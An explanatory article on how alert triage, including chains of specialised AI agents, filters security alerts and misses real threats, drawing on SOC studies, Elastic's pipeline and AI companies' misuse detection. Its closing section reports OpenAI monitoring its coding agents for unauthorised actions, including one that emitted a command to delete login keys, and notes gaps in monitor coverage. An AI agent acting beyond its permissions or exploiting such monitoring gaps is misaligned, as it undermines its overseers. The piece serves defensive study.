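# Specialised AI triage agents and the analysts they feed: how alerts are filtered and how real threats are missed

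## What alert triage is and how a real threat can be missed

Alert triage is the work of deciding which machine-generated warnings deserve a person's time. The warnings come from detectors, which are rules or statistical models that each monitor one kind of data, such as logins or network traffic, and raise an alert when the data match a pattern that may mean harm. Each alert is then either dismissed (closed as harmless) or escalated (passed to a person, or to a more senior one). When detectors raise more alerts than the staff can read, organisations put a filter between the detectors and the analysts, the people who review whatever gets through. The filter may be a set of fixed rules, a scoring model or a triage agent, which is an AI system that investigates an alert, for instance by searching logs, and then dismisses or escalates it. A specialised agent does this for a single data source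 or kind of threat, such as macOS computers or cloud accounts.

Most of the research concerns the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. In three other settings, software also flags cases for people to review. AI companies use detectors to flag possible misuse of their models, and staff review the flagged activity. In hospitals, software marks scans that may show a tumour or a bleed, and radiologists decide what the scans show. Banks use monitoring rules to flag payments, and investigators decide which ones to report as possible money laundering.

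### What happens to one alert

SOCs commonly sort their analysts into three tiers. Tier 1 makes the first decision on each new alert, tier 2 investigates what tier 1 escalates, and tier 3 does forensics and looks for intruders that set off no alert. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026), in *From Hype to ROI*, note that no formal standard prescribes this structure. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, put the typical SOC at two to ten people, so one person may well cover more than one tier.

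If a tier 1 analyst escalates a harmless alert, a colleague will look at it again and can close it. But an alert about a real threat may never get a second look once the analyst dismisses it, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026).

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the work in detail, drawing on the roughly fourteen months that two of the researchers spent as tier-1 analysts in a university's SOC. For an alert about traffic between a campus machine and a suspicious outside address, the analyst first checks the address against services that track malicious ones. The analyst then searches the central log system (the SIEM, for security information and event management) for the internal address that communicated with it. Two more lookups identify the device at that internal address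 and the person linked to the device. After these lookups, the analyst judges whether this is an intrusion and writes up the case. Copying values between browser tabs took up much of a shift, and the judgement took a small fraction of the time.

Sometimes none of these systems contains the fact needed to judge an alert. Fifteen of the alerts in the study came from one rule, which matches a default web address of a Cloudflare tunnel. Such a tunnel makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The AI assistant the researchers built marked these alerts as uncertain, but the analysts closed them as harmless because students on a campus network set up such tunnels all the time.

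### Why organisations filter

There is no standard count of how many alerts a SOC receives, and published figures differ by a factor of a thousand. Casoria and colleagues cite a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest environments near 1,000, but also cite other reports of well over 10,000. The best academic count comes from *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, in which Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million alerts from the SOC of a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. The SOC received about 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2020, and about 25,000 a day from the end of 2020 to mid-2022. In the later period, automatic blocking handled 45% of them, leaving nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine.

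The figures differ partly because they were counted at different points. The Illinois figures are the raw output of a single network-monitoring tool. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, give a smaller example of raw output from one company, where six rules in one tool raised 15,060 alerts in a week, some of them from a simulated attack. Counts taken after filtering are lower. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on automated attack investigation, describes a SOC that receives thousands of raw alerts a day and still has to investigate hundreds manually after filtering and removing duplicates.

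Vendors' surveys deserve more caution. In August 2026, Prophet Security, which sells AI for SOCs, presented a survey of 250 IT and security professionals. Davison (2026), in *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored*, reported that respondents' organisations left 28% of alerts uninvestigated on average, and that 60% of respondents said an uninvestigated alert had later turned into a serious incident. These figures are self-reported, and Prophet Security has a commercial interest in them.

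There is stronger evidence that most alerts are harmless. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts of the later period by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% and failed attacks for 27%. Another 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the rule correctly matched what it was written to match but the activity had a legitimate reason, such as the organisation's own security scan. The researchers could not determine the cause of the remaining 24%, which may include attacks that the SOC missed. So the share of "real" alerts is 0.01% if only successful attacks count, and at least 27% if failed attacks count too.

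The often-quoted figure of 99% false positives has a weaker basis. It is one lead analyst's estimate, given in an interview for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022). The paper's 21 interviews are more useful for explaining where harmless alerts come from. One interviewee had a customer that sold furniture listed as a "drop table", which is also a database command that attackers use. Every sale set off an alert, and the SOC could not switch the rule off without missing real database attacks.

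Analysts who work through a stream like this may start to miss real attacks, a problem known as alert fatigue. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) lists the ways analysts cope: they suppress whole categories of alert, skim by severity, or rely on the scores that their tools assign. The survey proposes three measurable signs of fatigue: the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of harmless alerts that analysts judge malicious, and the drop in an analyst's accuracy over a shift. Its evidence for the drop in accuracy is mainly self-reports from analysts and practitioners.

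Studies also differ on how much harmless alerts matter. In an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues, SOC staff did not regard false positives as a significant problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that this is because analysts use the term only for a tool's errors and do not blame the tool for a benign trigger. Both kinds of alert create the same workload, and both count as false positives when a filter is measured, because they are harmless events treated as threats.

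### What a good filter still misses

Suppose detectors raise 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real threats. A filter passes 95% of the real ones to analysts, and wrongly passes 5% of the harmless ones as well. On an average day the alerts divide like this:

| | Escalated | Dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

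Recall is the share of real threats that the filter catches, here 95%. The other 5% is the false-negative rate. A false negative, or miss, is a real threat that the system or the analyst treats as harmless. At half a miss a day, the filter dismisses one real threat every two days, or about 180 a year.

Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real. Here it is 9.5 out of 509, or just under 2%, even though the filter is right 95% of the time about both kinds of alert. Precision is low because the base rate, the share of all alerts that are real, is only 0.1%, so the 5% of 9,990 harmless alerts that the filter wrongly escalates far outnumber the 95% of ten real ones that it catches. If 1,000 of the 10,000 alerts were real, the same filter would have a precision of 68%. If only one were real, which is about the rate at the Illinois centre, precision would fall to 0.2%. Ndichu and colleagues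 credit the security researcher Axelsson with formalising this problem more than two decades ago, and better detectors have not removed it.

Negative predictive value is the share of dismissed alerts that really were harmless. In the example it is 99.995%, but that is almost no evidence that the filter catches threats, since a filter that dismissed all 10,000 alerts would still score 99.9%. The high percentage also helps explain why misses are so hard to measure, since someone reading dismissed alerts at random would have to read about 19,000 to expect one real threat.

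The organisation accepts some missed threats in return for a lower investigation load, the share of alerts sent to analysts, which here is 5.1%. Casoria and colleagues assume, based on practitioners' experience, that a low-severity alert takes ten minutes of work. At that rate, all 10,000 alerts would fill more than 200 eight-hour shifts every day. The 509 sent to analysts would fill about eleven, still more than a typical SOC can staff.

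The example treats each real alert as a separate attack, but in actual data, attacks can produce very different numbers of alerts. The 0.01% of alerts that Yang and colleagues tied to successful attacks were 1,114 alerts from just three attacks. One attack produced 1,101 of them. Another, in which someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, produced a single alert on a day with almost 25,000. A filter with 95% recall would very probably pass some of the 1,101 to analysts, unless it dismissed them all for the same reason, but it would have only one chance to catch the cryptocurrency miner.

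### Five places where a threat can be lost

The filter's recall covers only one stretch of the path from attack to response. A real threat can drop out at any of five places:

1. No detector raises an alert.
2. A triage agent dismisses the alert.
3. The ranking puts the alert too low for an analyst to reach it.
4. An analyst reads the alert and dismisses it.
5. Someone recognises the threat, but nobody acts on it.

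Some attacks trigger no alert, a problem that complaints about too many alerts can obscure. Eleven attacks succeeded at the Illinois centre during the period that Yang and colleagues studied, and four of them triggered no relevant alert in the network-monitoring tool. All four involved compromised user accounts. The users themselves reported two, and other people or tools found the rest. The SOC had other detectors, so four in eleven is not its overall miss rate. The count also leaves out any attacks that nobody noticed. Organisations sometimes add to the problem by switching off noisy rules. In the vendor survey that Davison reported, 40% of respondents said their organisation had disabled detection rules, or considered it, because it could not investigate the resulting alerts.

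In the example, the triage agent dismisses an average of half a real threat a day, but the 5% dismissal rate behind that figure is only an assumption. Tsegai and colleagues ran six agent designs on the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded attack scenario. The designs dismissed between 3% and 70% of the attack alerts, depending on how they organised the investigation.

Ranking can cause analysts to miss a threat that nobody has misjudged. In the procedure that Uetz and colleagues model, analysts start with the highest risk score and work downwards until their time runs out, leaving the remaining alerts unread. An alert they do reach may have waited too long. In November 2021 an attacker got into a server at the Illinois centre through a database account that had no password. The break-in triggered no alert. The first alert came at 03:44, when the server began scanning outside machines, and an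 analyst cut the server off at 07:11. By then the attacker had used it to guess passwords over more than 5,000 connections. Yang and colleagues do not attribute the delay to ranking, but they found that the SOC discovered most attacks during working hours, when more people were on duty.

Analysts can still misjudge an alert after reading it. Moosmann and colleagues showed 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC and asked whether each was a true or false alarm, and why. The analysts decided correctly in 83% of their answers, but only 39% of their explanations matched the actual cause. The wrong answers include both real threats dismissed and false alarms taken as real, so the 83% doesn't give a miss rate. The gap is still worrying, because an analyst who correctly closes an alert for the wrong reason may close a similar one that is real. Analysts may also check less carefully once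 a filter has a good record, a tendency known as automation complacency.

In the 2013 breach of the US retailer Target, a threat got past all four of these points and was still missed. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed detection tool flagged the malware that attackers had planted to steal customers' card data. Target's SOC in Bangalore escalated the alert to the SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off. Many SOCs do the same, because after enough false positives they do not trust a detector to interrupt the business.

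## How an alert passes through a chain of specialised agents

Elastic, which sells software for searching logs and detecting attacks, has published a step-by-step account of the triage pipeline in its own SOC. The pipeline handles tens of thousands of alerts a month from thousands of laptops, servers and cloud machines. The time and cost figures all come from Elastic, which has a commercial interest in them because the pipeline runs on its product.

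A fixed program, which Elastic calls a workflow, moves each alert from one step to the next. Elastic chose a program over an AI agent for this because a program behaves the same way every time, runs fast and uses no tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who may dismiss the alert, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed queries | The alert and its rule's tags | A match with known company equipment or activity, or no match | **First closing point:** the workflow, on a single match |
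| 2. Enrichment | Names, addresses and accounts from the alert | A note drawn from more than 20 data sources | Nobody |
| 3. Initial triage agent | Selected alert fields, the note and a library of threat research | A verdict and a confidence level | **Second closing point:** the workflow, if the agent is highly confident of a false positive |
| 4. Specialised agents | The case file and the logs of one domain | One factual report per agent | Nobody |
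| 5. Final review agent | The case file and the threat library | A verdict and a full report | **Third closing point:** the workflow, if the agent is highly confident of a false positive |
| 6. Analyst | The finished case | A decision to act, close or escalate | The analyst, on the case and anything else they look up |

Suppose someone at an outside internet address creates a new role in the company's account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A role is a set of permissions, so an intruder might create one to gain more access, but an engineer might also create one as part of normal work. A detection rule raises an alert.

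### Fixed queries

The engineers who write a detection rule also tag it with the kinds of checks that can show its alerts are harmless. For an alert tied to an internet address, like this one, the workflow runs up to 16 database queries to check whether the address belongs to known company infrastructure. One query searches the records of Okta, the staff sign-in service, for a low-risk sign-in from the same address in the past 24 hours. If any query finds a match, the workflow closes the alert with a reason code and does not open a case.

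Elastic holds that a query should do any check it can settle. A query uses no tokens, and an engineer can read it to see exactly why an alert closed. A language model may invent a fact, reason differently from one run to the next, or follow instructions an attacker has planted in the data.

A query can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake every time. The Okta query, as Elastic prints it, compares only the address and does not check whether the person who signed in is the person named in the alert. An attacker working through an employee's infected laptop, or from the same office network, would share an address with a legitimate sign-in, and the workflow would close the alert. Since one match is enough to close an alert, each extra query adds another way for a real threat to be missed.

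The tags also need upkeep. If a rule lacks the right tag, the workflow skips some checks, which is fairly safe because the alert then goes on to the agents. An outdated tag could do more harm by making the workflow run a check that no longer shows that an alert is harmless.

### Enrichment and the first verdict

If no query matches, the workflow gathers the background facts that an analyst would otherwise look up by hand, a step called enrichment. For the AWS alert, the note would cover the user's job, location and assigned computer, the places and devices they signed in from over the past week, and the owner of the cloud account. It would also list the outside address's activity in other cloud services and every alert from the past 72 hours that involved the same user, machine or address.

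The note also includes recent cases involving the same addresses or accounts, and flags any that ended as false positives on the same kind of alert. This helps with recurring harmless activity, but if an analyst dismissed a real threat by mistake, that decision becomes evidence for dismissing the next similar alert.

Nobody can dismiss an alert during enrichment, but the agents depend heavily on the data collected at this stage, and Elastic names this dependence as a main limitation of AI triage. Threshold alerts, which a rule raises when a count of events passes a set limit, already need separate treatment because they lack the details of individual events that the standard queries use.

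The initial triage agent receives the note and a few fields from the alert. Elastic leaves out the full alert record to save tokens, although the agent can fetch it. The agent can also search Elastic Security Labs' published research on malware and attackers' techniques. Its answer must begin with a line in a fixed format that gives a verdict (true or false positive), an assessment (malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign) and a confidence level (high or low). The workflow reads this line and closes the alert if the verdict is false positive and the confidence is high.

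According to Elastic, an alert closed at this stage is usually closed within a minute of being raised, and handling it takes about 50,000 tokens. The company estimates that an analyst would have needed at least 15 minutes, and that a general-purpose agent can use 500,000 tokens or more.

Any other answer, even a low-confidence false positive, sends the alert on for a fuller investigation. This is a sensible safeguard, but it catches mistaken dismissals only if the agent rates them below high confidence. The agent assigns that rating itself, and Elastic's account of the pipeline includes no figure for how many high-confidence dismissals turned out to be real threats.

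### Specialised agents that give no verdict

The workflow now opens a case file and adds the alert, the enrichment note and the rule's investigation guide. It then picks specialised agents based on the alert's data source. Elastic lists eleven, including separate agents for macOS, Windows and Linux, for Okta, and for each of the three big cloud services. The AWS alert goes to the AWS agent and to another that compares activity across clouds. An alert from a Mac goes to the macOS agent, and the cloud agents don't run.

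Elastic has published a condensed version of the macOS agent's instructions. The agent starts from the program that set off the alert and traces which program launched it, going back at most two further steps. It checks the commands for misuse of scripts, for programs running from temporary folders, and for changes that would make a program restart automatically. Then it looks for new files in certain folders and for unusual outbound connections. It has 120 seconds to do all this and write a report with a diagram of the programs involved, two or three key observations and a timeline.

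The instructions forbid the agent to call anything malicious or benign, because Elastic doesn't want an interpretation from one domain to bias the final verdict. Without the rule, an AWS agent that found nothing odd in the AWS logs might write "benign", and the final reviewer might take that as a judgement on the whole incident.

The rule removes only some of the bias. The macOS agent still chooses which two or three observations to report, and that choice shapes the verdict. It must also stop tracing when it reaches certain common programs, including Terminal and Python, because Elastic considers tracing further a waste of the query budget. If an attack ran through one of these programs, the trace could end before it reached the cause. The final reviewer also sees the initial triage agent's verdict, which is in the same case file. Elastic may not apply the rule to every agent, since a checklist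 it later published for one of its forensics agents ends with an instruction to give a verdict.

Choosing agents by data source also has a weakness. If an intruder steals a cloud password from a Mac, there may be evidence both on the Mac and in the cloud, but an alert from the Mac brings in only the macOS agent. The enrichment note partly makes up for this because it covers the user's other recent alerts and the address's activity in the cloud.

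### The final review and the analyst

The final review agent can read the case file and search the threat library, but it cannot query any logs. Elastic says this restriction ties the report to evidence that someone can check, and forces the people who build the workflow to make sure everything relevant is in the file beforehand.

In Elastic's example of a final report, the agent judges the new AWS role malicious with high confidence because the outside address matches no Okta session and no company equipment. Here the absence of matching records suggested a threat, but missing records can also make an attack look harmless. The reviewer cannot check whether a log is complete, so the best it can do is report low confidence.

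If the verdict is a high-confidence false positive, the workflow closes both the case and the alert. For a high-confidence true positive, it can raise the severity of the case and message the analysts. All other cases stay open for an analyst, with the agent's summary at the top and the evidence underneath. Elastic says the whole process takes under three minutes, compared with 30 minutes for a manual investigation.

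An alert reaches a person only if it gets past all three points where it can be closed, so the real threats wrongly closed at each point add up. The system records a searchable reason for every automatic closure. Analysts can look up any closed alert, but Elastic does not say how often they do.

### Who may dismiss an alert

A SOC can also use an agent without letting it dismiss alerts. Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou built a single general agent for a university SOC, described in *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*. The agent plans its own investigation, queries the logs and drafts a report with a verdict. An analyst reviews every report before the alert can close, so analysts still have to get through the whole queue.

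The agent saved a modest amount of time. Two of the researchers worked through eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent. They reported an average saving of about 40%, although the times they list add up to a 36% saving. The saving depended heavily on the order, since the agent-assisted attempt took less than half as long when it came second, but total times for the two methods were nearly equal when it came first. The fairest comparison is between first attempts, which averaged ten minutes with the agent and sixteen without, though on different tickets.

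Elastic has tried more than one arrangement in its own SOC. In August 2026, it described a first-level stage in which one agent looks for patterns in the past 30 days of closed cases, a second investigates and a third writes a summary. An analyst can then close the case with one click in the messaging app Slack. The company reported that the AI's verdicts agreed with the analysts' in 92% of cases, up from 60% before it gave the agents more context. Elastic presents the specialised agents as the natural next step. In a later article, Elastic automation engineer Maggie Musquez wrote about the SOC's decision to let AI close 12% of cases on its own.

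Elastic's customers can choose how much autonomy to give AlertZero, the company's new set of AI agents. Help Net Security's *Elastic puts AI agents to work on the SOC alert backlog* (2026) describes three levels, though not every agent offers all three. At the manual level, an analyst must approve each action an agent proposes, such as closing a false positive or cutting a computer off from the network. At the assisted level, agents can look into detection rules and gaps in coverage by themselves but need approval to change anything. At the supervised level, they carry out selected actions and analysts review the results afterwards. When an analyst approves an action, the system records it as the analyst's own decision, even if the agent did all the investigating.

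### CORTEX and the case for dividing the work

Elastic's account explains why the company divided the work among agents but includes no test of whether this catches more attacks. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) compared a multi-agent system with single agents on the same alerts. More than half of its authors work for Fluency Security, a security company.

In CORTEX, an orchestrator agent manages the process and a behaviour analysis agent decides which of seven investigation routines fit the alert. Each routine has its own evidence agent, which queries user records, device records or logs and applies a fixed test. The impossible-travel routine, for instance, looks for logins more than 500 miles apart in too short a time for the journey. A reasoning and coordination agent then combines the findings into a verdict and a report.

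CORTEX escalates an alert if any routine calls for escalation, whereas Elastic's first step can dismiss one on a single matching query. But CORTEX is less cautious than Elastic's pipeline when evidence is missing, because it labels such alerts "undetermined", one of its four categories of alert that need no action. In Elastic's pipeline, a low-confidence verdict from the final reviewer leaves the case open for a person.

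The researchers collected several thousand investigations from company SOCs and used the analysts' final decisions as the correct answers. An alert counted as actionable if the analysts had escalated it to an incident. They compared CORTEX with two single agents, one that only read the alert and one that could call the same tools as CORTEX.

| | Single agent, no tools | Single agent with tools | CORTEX |
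|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score on actionable alerts | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| F1 score on non-actionable alerts | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| False-positive rate | 29.8% | 24.9% | 14.2% |
| Recall on actionable alerts (calculated below) | 65% | 69% | 78% |
| Tool calls per alert | 0 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Tokens per alert | 2,100 | 4,152 | 23,600 |
| Median time per alert | 28 s | 44.6 s | 152.4 s |

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, so on its own it does not show how many threats a system missed. Wei and colleagues list recall among their measures but leave it out of their results. It is possible to work it out from the other figures. The formula is

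F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of actionable alerts that the system escalates, FP the number of harmless alerts it escalates, and FN the number of actionable alerts it dismisses. For every 100 errors of either kind, an F1 of 0.78 means 177 correct escalations. By the same formula, the 0.86 for non-actionable alerts means 307 correct dismissals. With a false-positive rate of 14.2%, about 51 of the 100 errors must be harmless alerts that CORTEX escalated, which leaves 49 actionable alerts that it dismissed. So it caught 177 out of 226, or 78%.

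This calculation uses the usual definition of the false-positive rate, the share of harmless alerts that the system escalates. The paper's wording is unclear and could also mean the share of dismissals that were wrong. But all three systems were tested on the same alerts, so the proportion of actionable alerts should be the same for each, and only the usual definition gives that result, at about 39%.

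CORTEX dismissed about 22% of the alerts that analysts had escalated, compared with about 31% for the single agent with tools, and it escalated far fewer harmless alerts. High precision is much easier to achieve on a test set in which 39% of alerts are actionable than in a live SOC. At the same error rates, in the earlier example of 10,000 alerts a day and ten real threats, CORTEX would send analysts about eight real threats and 1,400 harmless alerts, while the single agent with tools would send about seven real threats and 2,500 harmless alerts.

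It isn't clear how much of the gain comes from dividing the work. CORTEX made more than twice as many tool calls as the single agent, so it had more evidence. Its evidence agents also had tests calibrated for each routine. A single agent given the same tests and encouraged to look up more facts might have closed part of the gap.

### What specialisation costs and saves

CORTEX used 5.7 times as many tokens as the single agent with tools, but on a Windows alert at Elastic, the specialised agents used far fewer tokens than a single broad agent. Jewitt, in *Inside Elastic InfoSec's agentic SOC*, reports that the specialised agents used about 113,000 tokens and cost $0.69, while the broad agent used about 649,000, also a 5.7-fold difference, and cost $3.42. The broad agent had 14 "skills", which are instruction files that it selects and opens as needed.

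The results differ mainly because the single agents differ. Each call to a language model includes the whole conversation so far, so the number of calls largely determines the cost. The single agent in the CORTEX study made few tool calls, and dividing the work among several agents added messages between them. Elastic's broad agent had to work out what to do as it went. In a closer test on four macOS alerts, the broad agent averaged 12 model calls and the specialised macOS agent four. More than half of the broad agent's calls were deliberation that gathered no new evidence. Elastic's specialised agents also rarely need to exchange messages, because a fixed program assigns the work and they all read the same enrichment note.

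The specialised macOS agent was also more consistent. It traced the chain of programs behind the alert in all four runs, while the broad agent did so in only two. An agent that skips this step could miss an attack that only the chain of programs would reveal.

Jewitt acknowledges that the samples are small. The figure for specialised agents on the Windows alert is also an estimate, the sum of typical token use by the specialised agents and the final reviewer. It leaves out the initial triage agent, but adding 50,000 tokens for it would still bring the total to about a quarter of the broad agent's. A bigger limitation is that Jewitt measured cost, time and whether the agent completed a step, but did not report whether either design reached the right verdict more often.

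A single agent is simpler to build than a chain of specialised ones. A team can extend it by writing one new skill, whereas adding a specialised agent also means changing the workflow. A single agent can also follow evidence from one domain into another. An analyst who starts with a suspicious program on a Mac and then notices a strange Okta sign-in can ask the same agent to investigate both. Elastic keeps its broad agent for investigations that an analyst leads.

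Narrow instructions also save money by ending investigations sooner. One of Elastic's forensics agents was told to stop after at most 12 rounds, but it regularly made 14 to 19 model calls because it kept finding another reasonable thing to check. Elastic replaced the limit with a list of three steps, after which the agent had to give its verdict without pursuing any remaining hypotheses, and the number of calls fell to between seven and nine. Elastic warns that too strict a list can cut off necessary steps, and it advises teams to compare an agent's output before and after such a change. But it suggests using only two to four test conversations per agent to decide what to cut, then rerunning the same ones to check the result. If a step matters in only one investigation out of a hundred, such a small test will almost certainly not reveal the effect of removing it.

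## How AI companies find misuse and decide what to escalate

AI companies also filter alerts before they reach staff, but these alerts concern what people ask a model to do and, in some cases, what the model does when it works alone. A SOC analyst can often settle an alert by finding out who owns an address, while a reviewer at an AI company has to judge a person's intent from what they have typed. The reviewer then has to choose whether to do nothing, send a warning, ban the account or call the police. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, have publicly described parts of this work.

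### Harm that no single exchange reveals

Companies usually detect misuse with a classifier, a model that reads one exchange (a user's prompt and the reply) and scores it for a particular kind of harm. They can then calculate each user's violation rate, the share of that user's exchanges that the classifier flagged. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, published in February 2025, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues at Anthropic explain why this approach fails for some kinds of misuse. Four months earlier, the company had released a feature that lets Claude operate a computer.

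A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers by generating clicks that no interested customer made. The single click looks the same in both cases.

Suppose a classifier scores each exchange from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5, and that an ordinary click scores 0.02. A click farm and a tester that each make 5,000 clicks would both have no flagged exchanges, a violation rate of zero and an average score of 0.02. Lowering the threshold below 0.02 would flag them both. They differ in what they click on, but that information is lost when the classifier reduces each exchange to a number.

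Classifiers also look only for the harms their developers anticipated. Staff could search for other harms by reading unflagged traffic, but Sumers and colleagues consider this impractical at the scale of a modern AI service and think it could intrude on users' privacy.

### From many exchanges to one report on a user

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation, in which a language model summarises each exchange and then summarises the summaries. An exchange in which Claude operates a computer can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and screenshots. The summarising model reduces it to a few hundred tokens that record what the user wanted, what happened in the real world as a result, and details such as the language used.

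Because the summaries are short, the model can look at many exchanges together. Three hundred summaries of 300 tokens each come to 90,000 tokens, less than a single long exchange can take up. The model reads a batch like this, usually all from one user, and writes a usage summary that breaks down the kinds of activity and analyses their potential harms. For the click farm, it could report that the user's requests consist almost entirely of clicks on advertisements. It also cites representative exchanges so that a person can check the claim against the originals.

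Anthropic has the model assign a harm tier along with each summary so that staff know which users to look at first. It gives the model definitions of several tiers, with examples of behaviour for each, and the assigned tier determines what goes to human review. Anthropic also tells the model to flag anything plainly harmful that the definitions leave out. For example, the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions did not explicitly cover.

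The reviewer starts with the usage summary. If it seems to show a breach of Anthropic's rules, the reviewer reads the cited exchanges and a random sample of the user's others. The random sample matters because the model chose which exchanges to cite, and they may not be typical. Three exchanges about clicking on advertisements might come from a click farm, or from a tester who checked an advertisement three times in a month of other work. If the reviewer confirms the breach, Anthropic can warn or ban the user.

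This arrangement gives people more control over actions than Elastic's pipeline does, because a person confirms each violation before the company acts on it, but the model still selects which users people review.

### What the quality checks leave unmeasured

Everything after the first step depends on the summaries of single exchanges, so members of Anthropic's Safeguards team, which looks for misuse, compared some of them with the originals. The sample included real use and tests in which staff tried to misuse the model. The raters chose "yes", "mostly", "partially" or "no" for whether each summary was accurate, with nothing invented, and whether it was complete, with everything important included. They rated 96% of summaries at least "mostly" accurate, which Anthropic treats as good enough to judge harm, and 98% sufficiently complete.

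Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote these summaries, and Anthropic has since released much stronger models, so the error rates may well be lower now. A more lasting problem is that an average over all summaries does not show whether the few that matter are accurate. If 2% of summaries are incomplete, a user with 300 exchanges will have about six incomplete ones. That hardly affects the detection of a click farm, since the other 294 show the same pattern. But if the user tried only once to buy explosive ingredients, detection depends on one summary, and the system could miss the attempt entirely if that summary left it out. The Illinois supercomputing centre had the same difficulty with the cryptocurrency miner that set off only one alert.

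Sumers and colleagues acknowledge that usage summaries are harder to check because they contain more abstract inferences, but report that these summaries proved highly reliable in practice. They also report measuring the precision and recall of the harm tiers against reviewers' judgements and adjusting the instructions to improve them. They give no figures for either.

Even a high recall figure from this comparison could overstate how much misuse the system catches. Reviewers opened the original exchanges only if the usage summary made them suspect a problem. If a summary left out the harm, the reviewer would agree with the model that the user was harmless, and the comparison would count the dismissal as correct. Finding such misses would require reading the original exchanges from a random sample of users whom the system had rated harmless.

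Apart from activity by known testers, the most harmful behaviour Anthropic had seen by February 2025 was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. This finding is reassuring about the misuse the system could detect, and it fits with the company's observation that Claude regularly refused harmful requests, but it cannot show how much misuse went undetected.

### How the methods fit together

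Hierarchical summarisation is an addition to the classifiers. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes four methods that work on different amounts of data:

| Method | What it examines | What it is good at finding | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | One exchange, as it happens | Known kinds of harm | A changed or blocked reply, or action against the account |
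| Hierarchical summarisation | The exchanges of one user | Harm that appears only in aggregate | Human review, then a warning or ban |
| Clio | Conversations from many users, grouped by topic | Trends across the whole service | New or better safeguards |
| Threat intelligence | Unusual account activity and outside sources | Serious misuse that the other methods may miss | An investigation of the people involved |

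Each classifier is a version of Claude that Anthropic has instructed or trained to detect one kind of violation, and several can run on the same conversation. They are narrow, like Elastic's specialised agents, but they also act immediately. If a classifier detects a likely attempt to generate spam, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's reply or, in limited cases, stop Claude from replying. Because the classifiers process trillions of tokens, Anthropic must keep their cost and false positives low.

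Anthropic designed Clio to summarise conversations and group them by topic while protecting users' privacy. It might reveal that a new kind of request has become common, which a report on a single user would not show. Sumers and colleagues contrast Clio, which looks for patterns across many users, with hierarchical summarisation, which only the Safeguards team uses and which examines individual users in depth.

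The threat intelligence team looks for serious misuse using other leads, such as sudden spikes in an account's activity, industry reports and discussions on hacker forums. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases that this team disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases cover seven areas, including cyberattacks, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common misuse is or what share of it the company catches.

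They do show that a company can catch an attacker too late to prevent harm. In one group of cases, criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters stole several API keys, which are codes that give software access to a paid AI account. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks, broke into a French retail chain and probed another company's identity service. Some of the gang's break-ins went from first access to large-scale data theft within hours. Anthropic disrupted the activity in every case it describes, so each would count as a success when recall is calculated, even though the victims had already lost their data.

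A company also has only its own data to work with. In a February 2026 threat report, OpenAI noted that attackers seldom use only one platform, and that they combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts. Another company may therefore hold the evidence that would settle a case, much as evidence of a stolen cloud password may be in logs that Elastic's macOS agent does not read.

### Monitoring a company's own coding agents

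OpenAI also monitors the AI agents that write code inside the company. Here the possible threat is the agent itself, which may take unauthorised actions while trying to finish a task. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that this monitoring covered 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local setups that the company was still working to include.

The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of OpenAI's most powerful models at the time. For each session, it received everything the agent had seen and done, including the agent's calls to other software and its written reasoning. It graded suspicious sessions by severity, and the more severe cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Across tens of millions of sessions, the monitor raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is at most one alert per 10,000 sessions, few enough for people to read every alert.

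Grading severity can require a difficult judgement about what an agent was trying to do. In one session, after an automated loop had asked an agent for the time hundreds of times, the agent began to reply with text that looked like user commands, including one to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI interpreted this as extreme confusion more than as a serious attempt to manipulate anyone. A reviewer who looked only at the command could reasonably have graded the incident as more severe.

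Agents may behave differently in the uncovered 0.1% of traffic, because custom setups may give them unusual tools or permissions. At the same rate as the covered traffic, it would add only about one moderate alert to the 1,000. The actual rate could be different, and no monitor would record it.

OpenAI checked the monitor by comparing its alerts with incidents that employees had reported on their own. The monitor had flagged all of these incidents and others that nobody had reported. The comparison is only a partial test of recall, because employees tend to report what is easy to notice.

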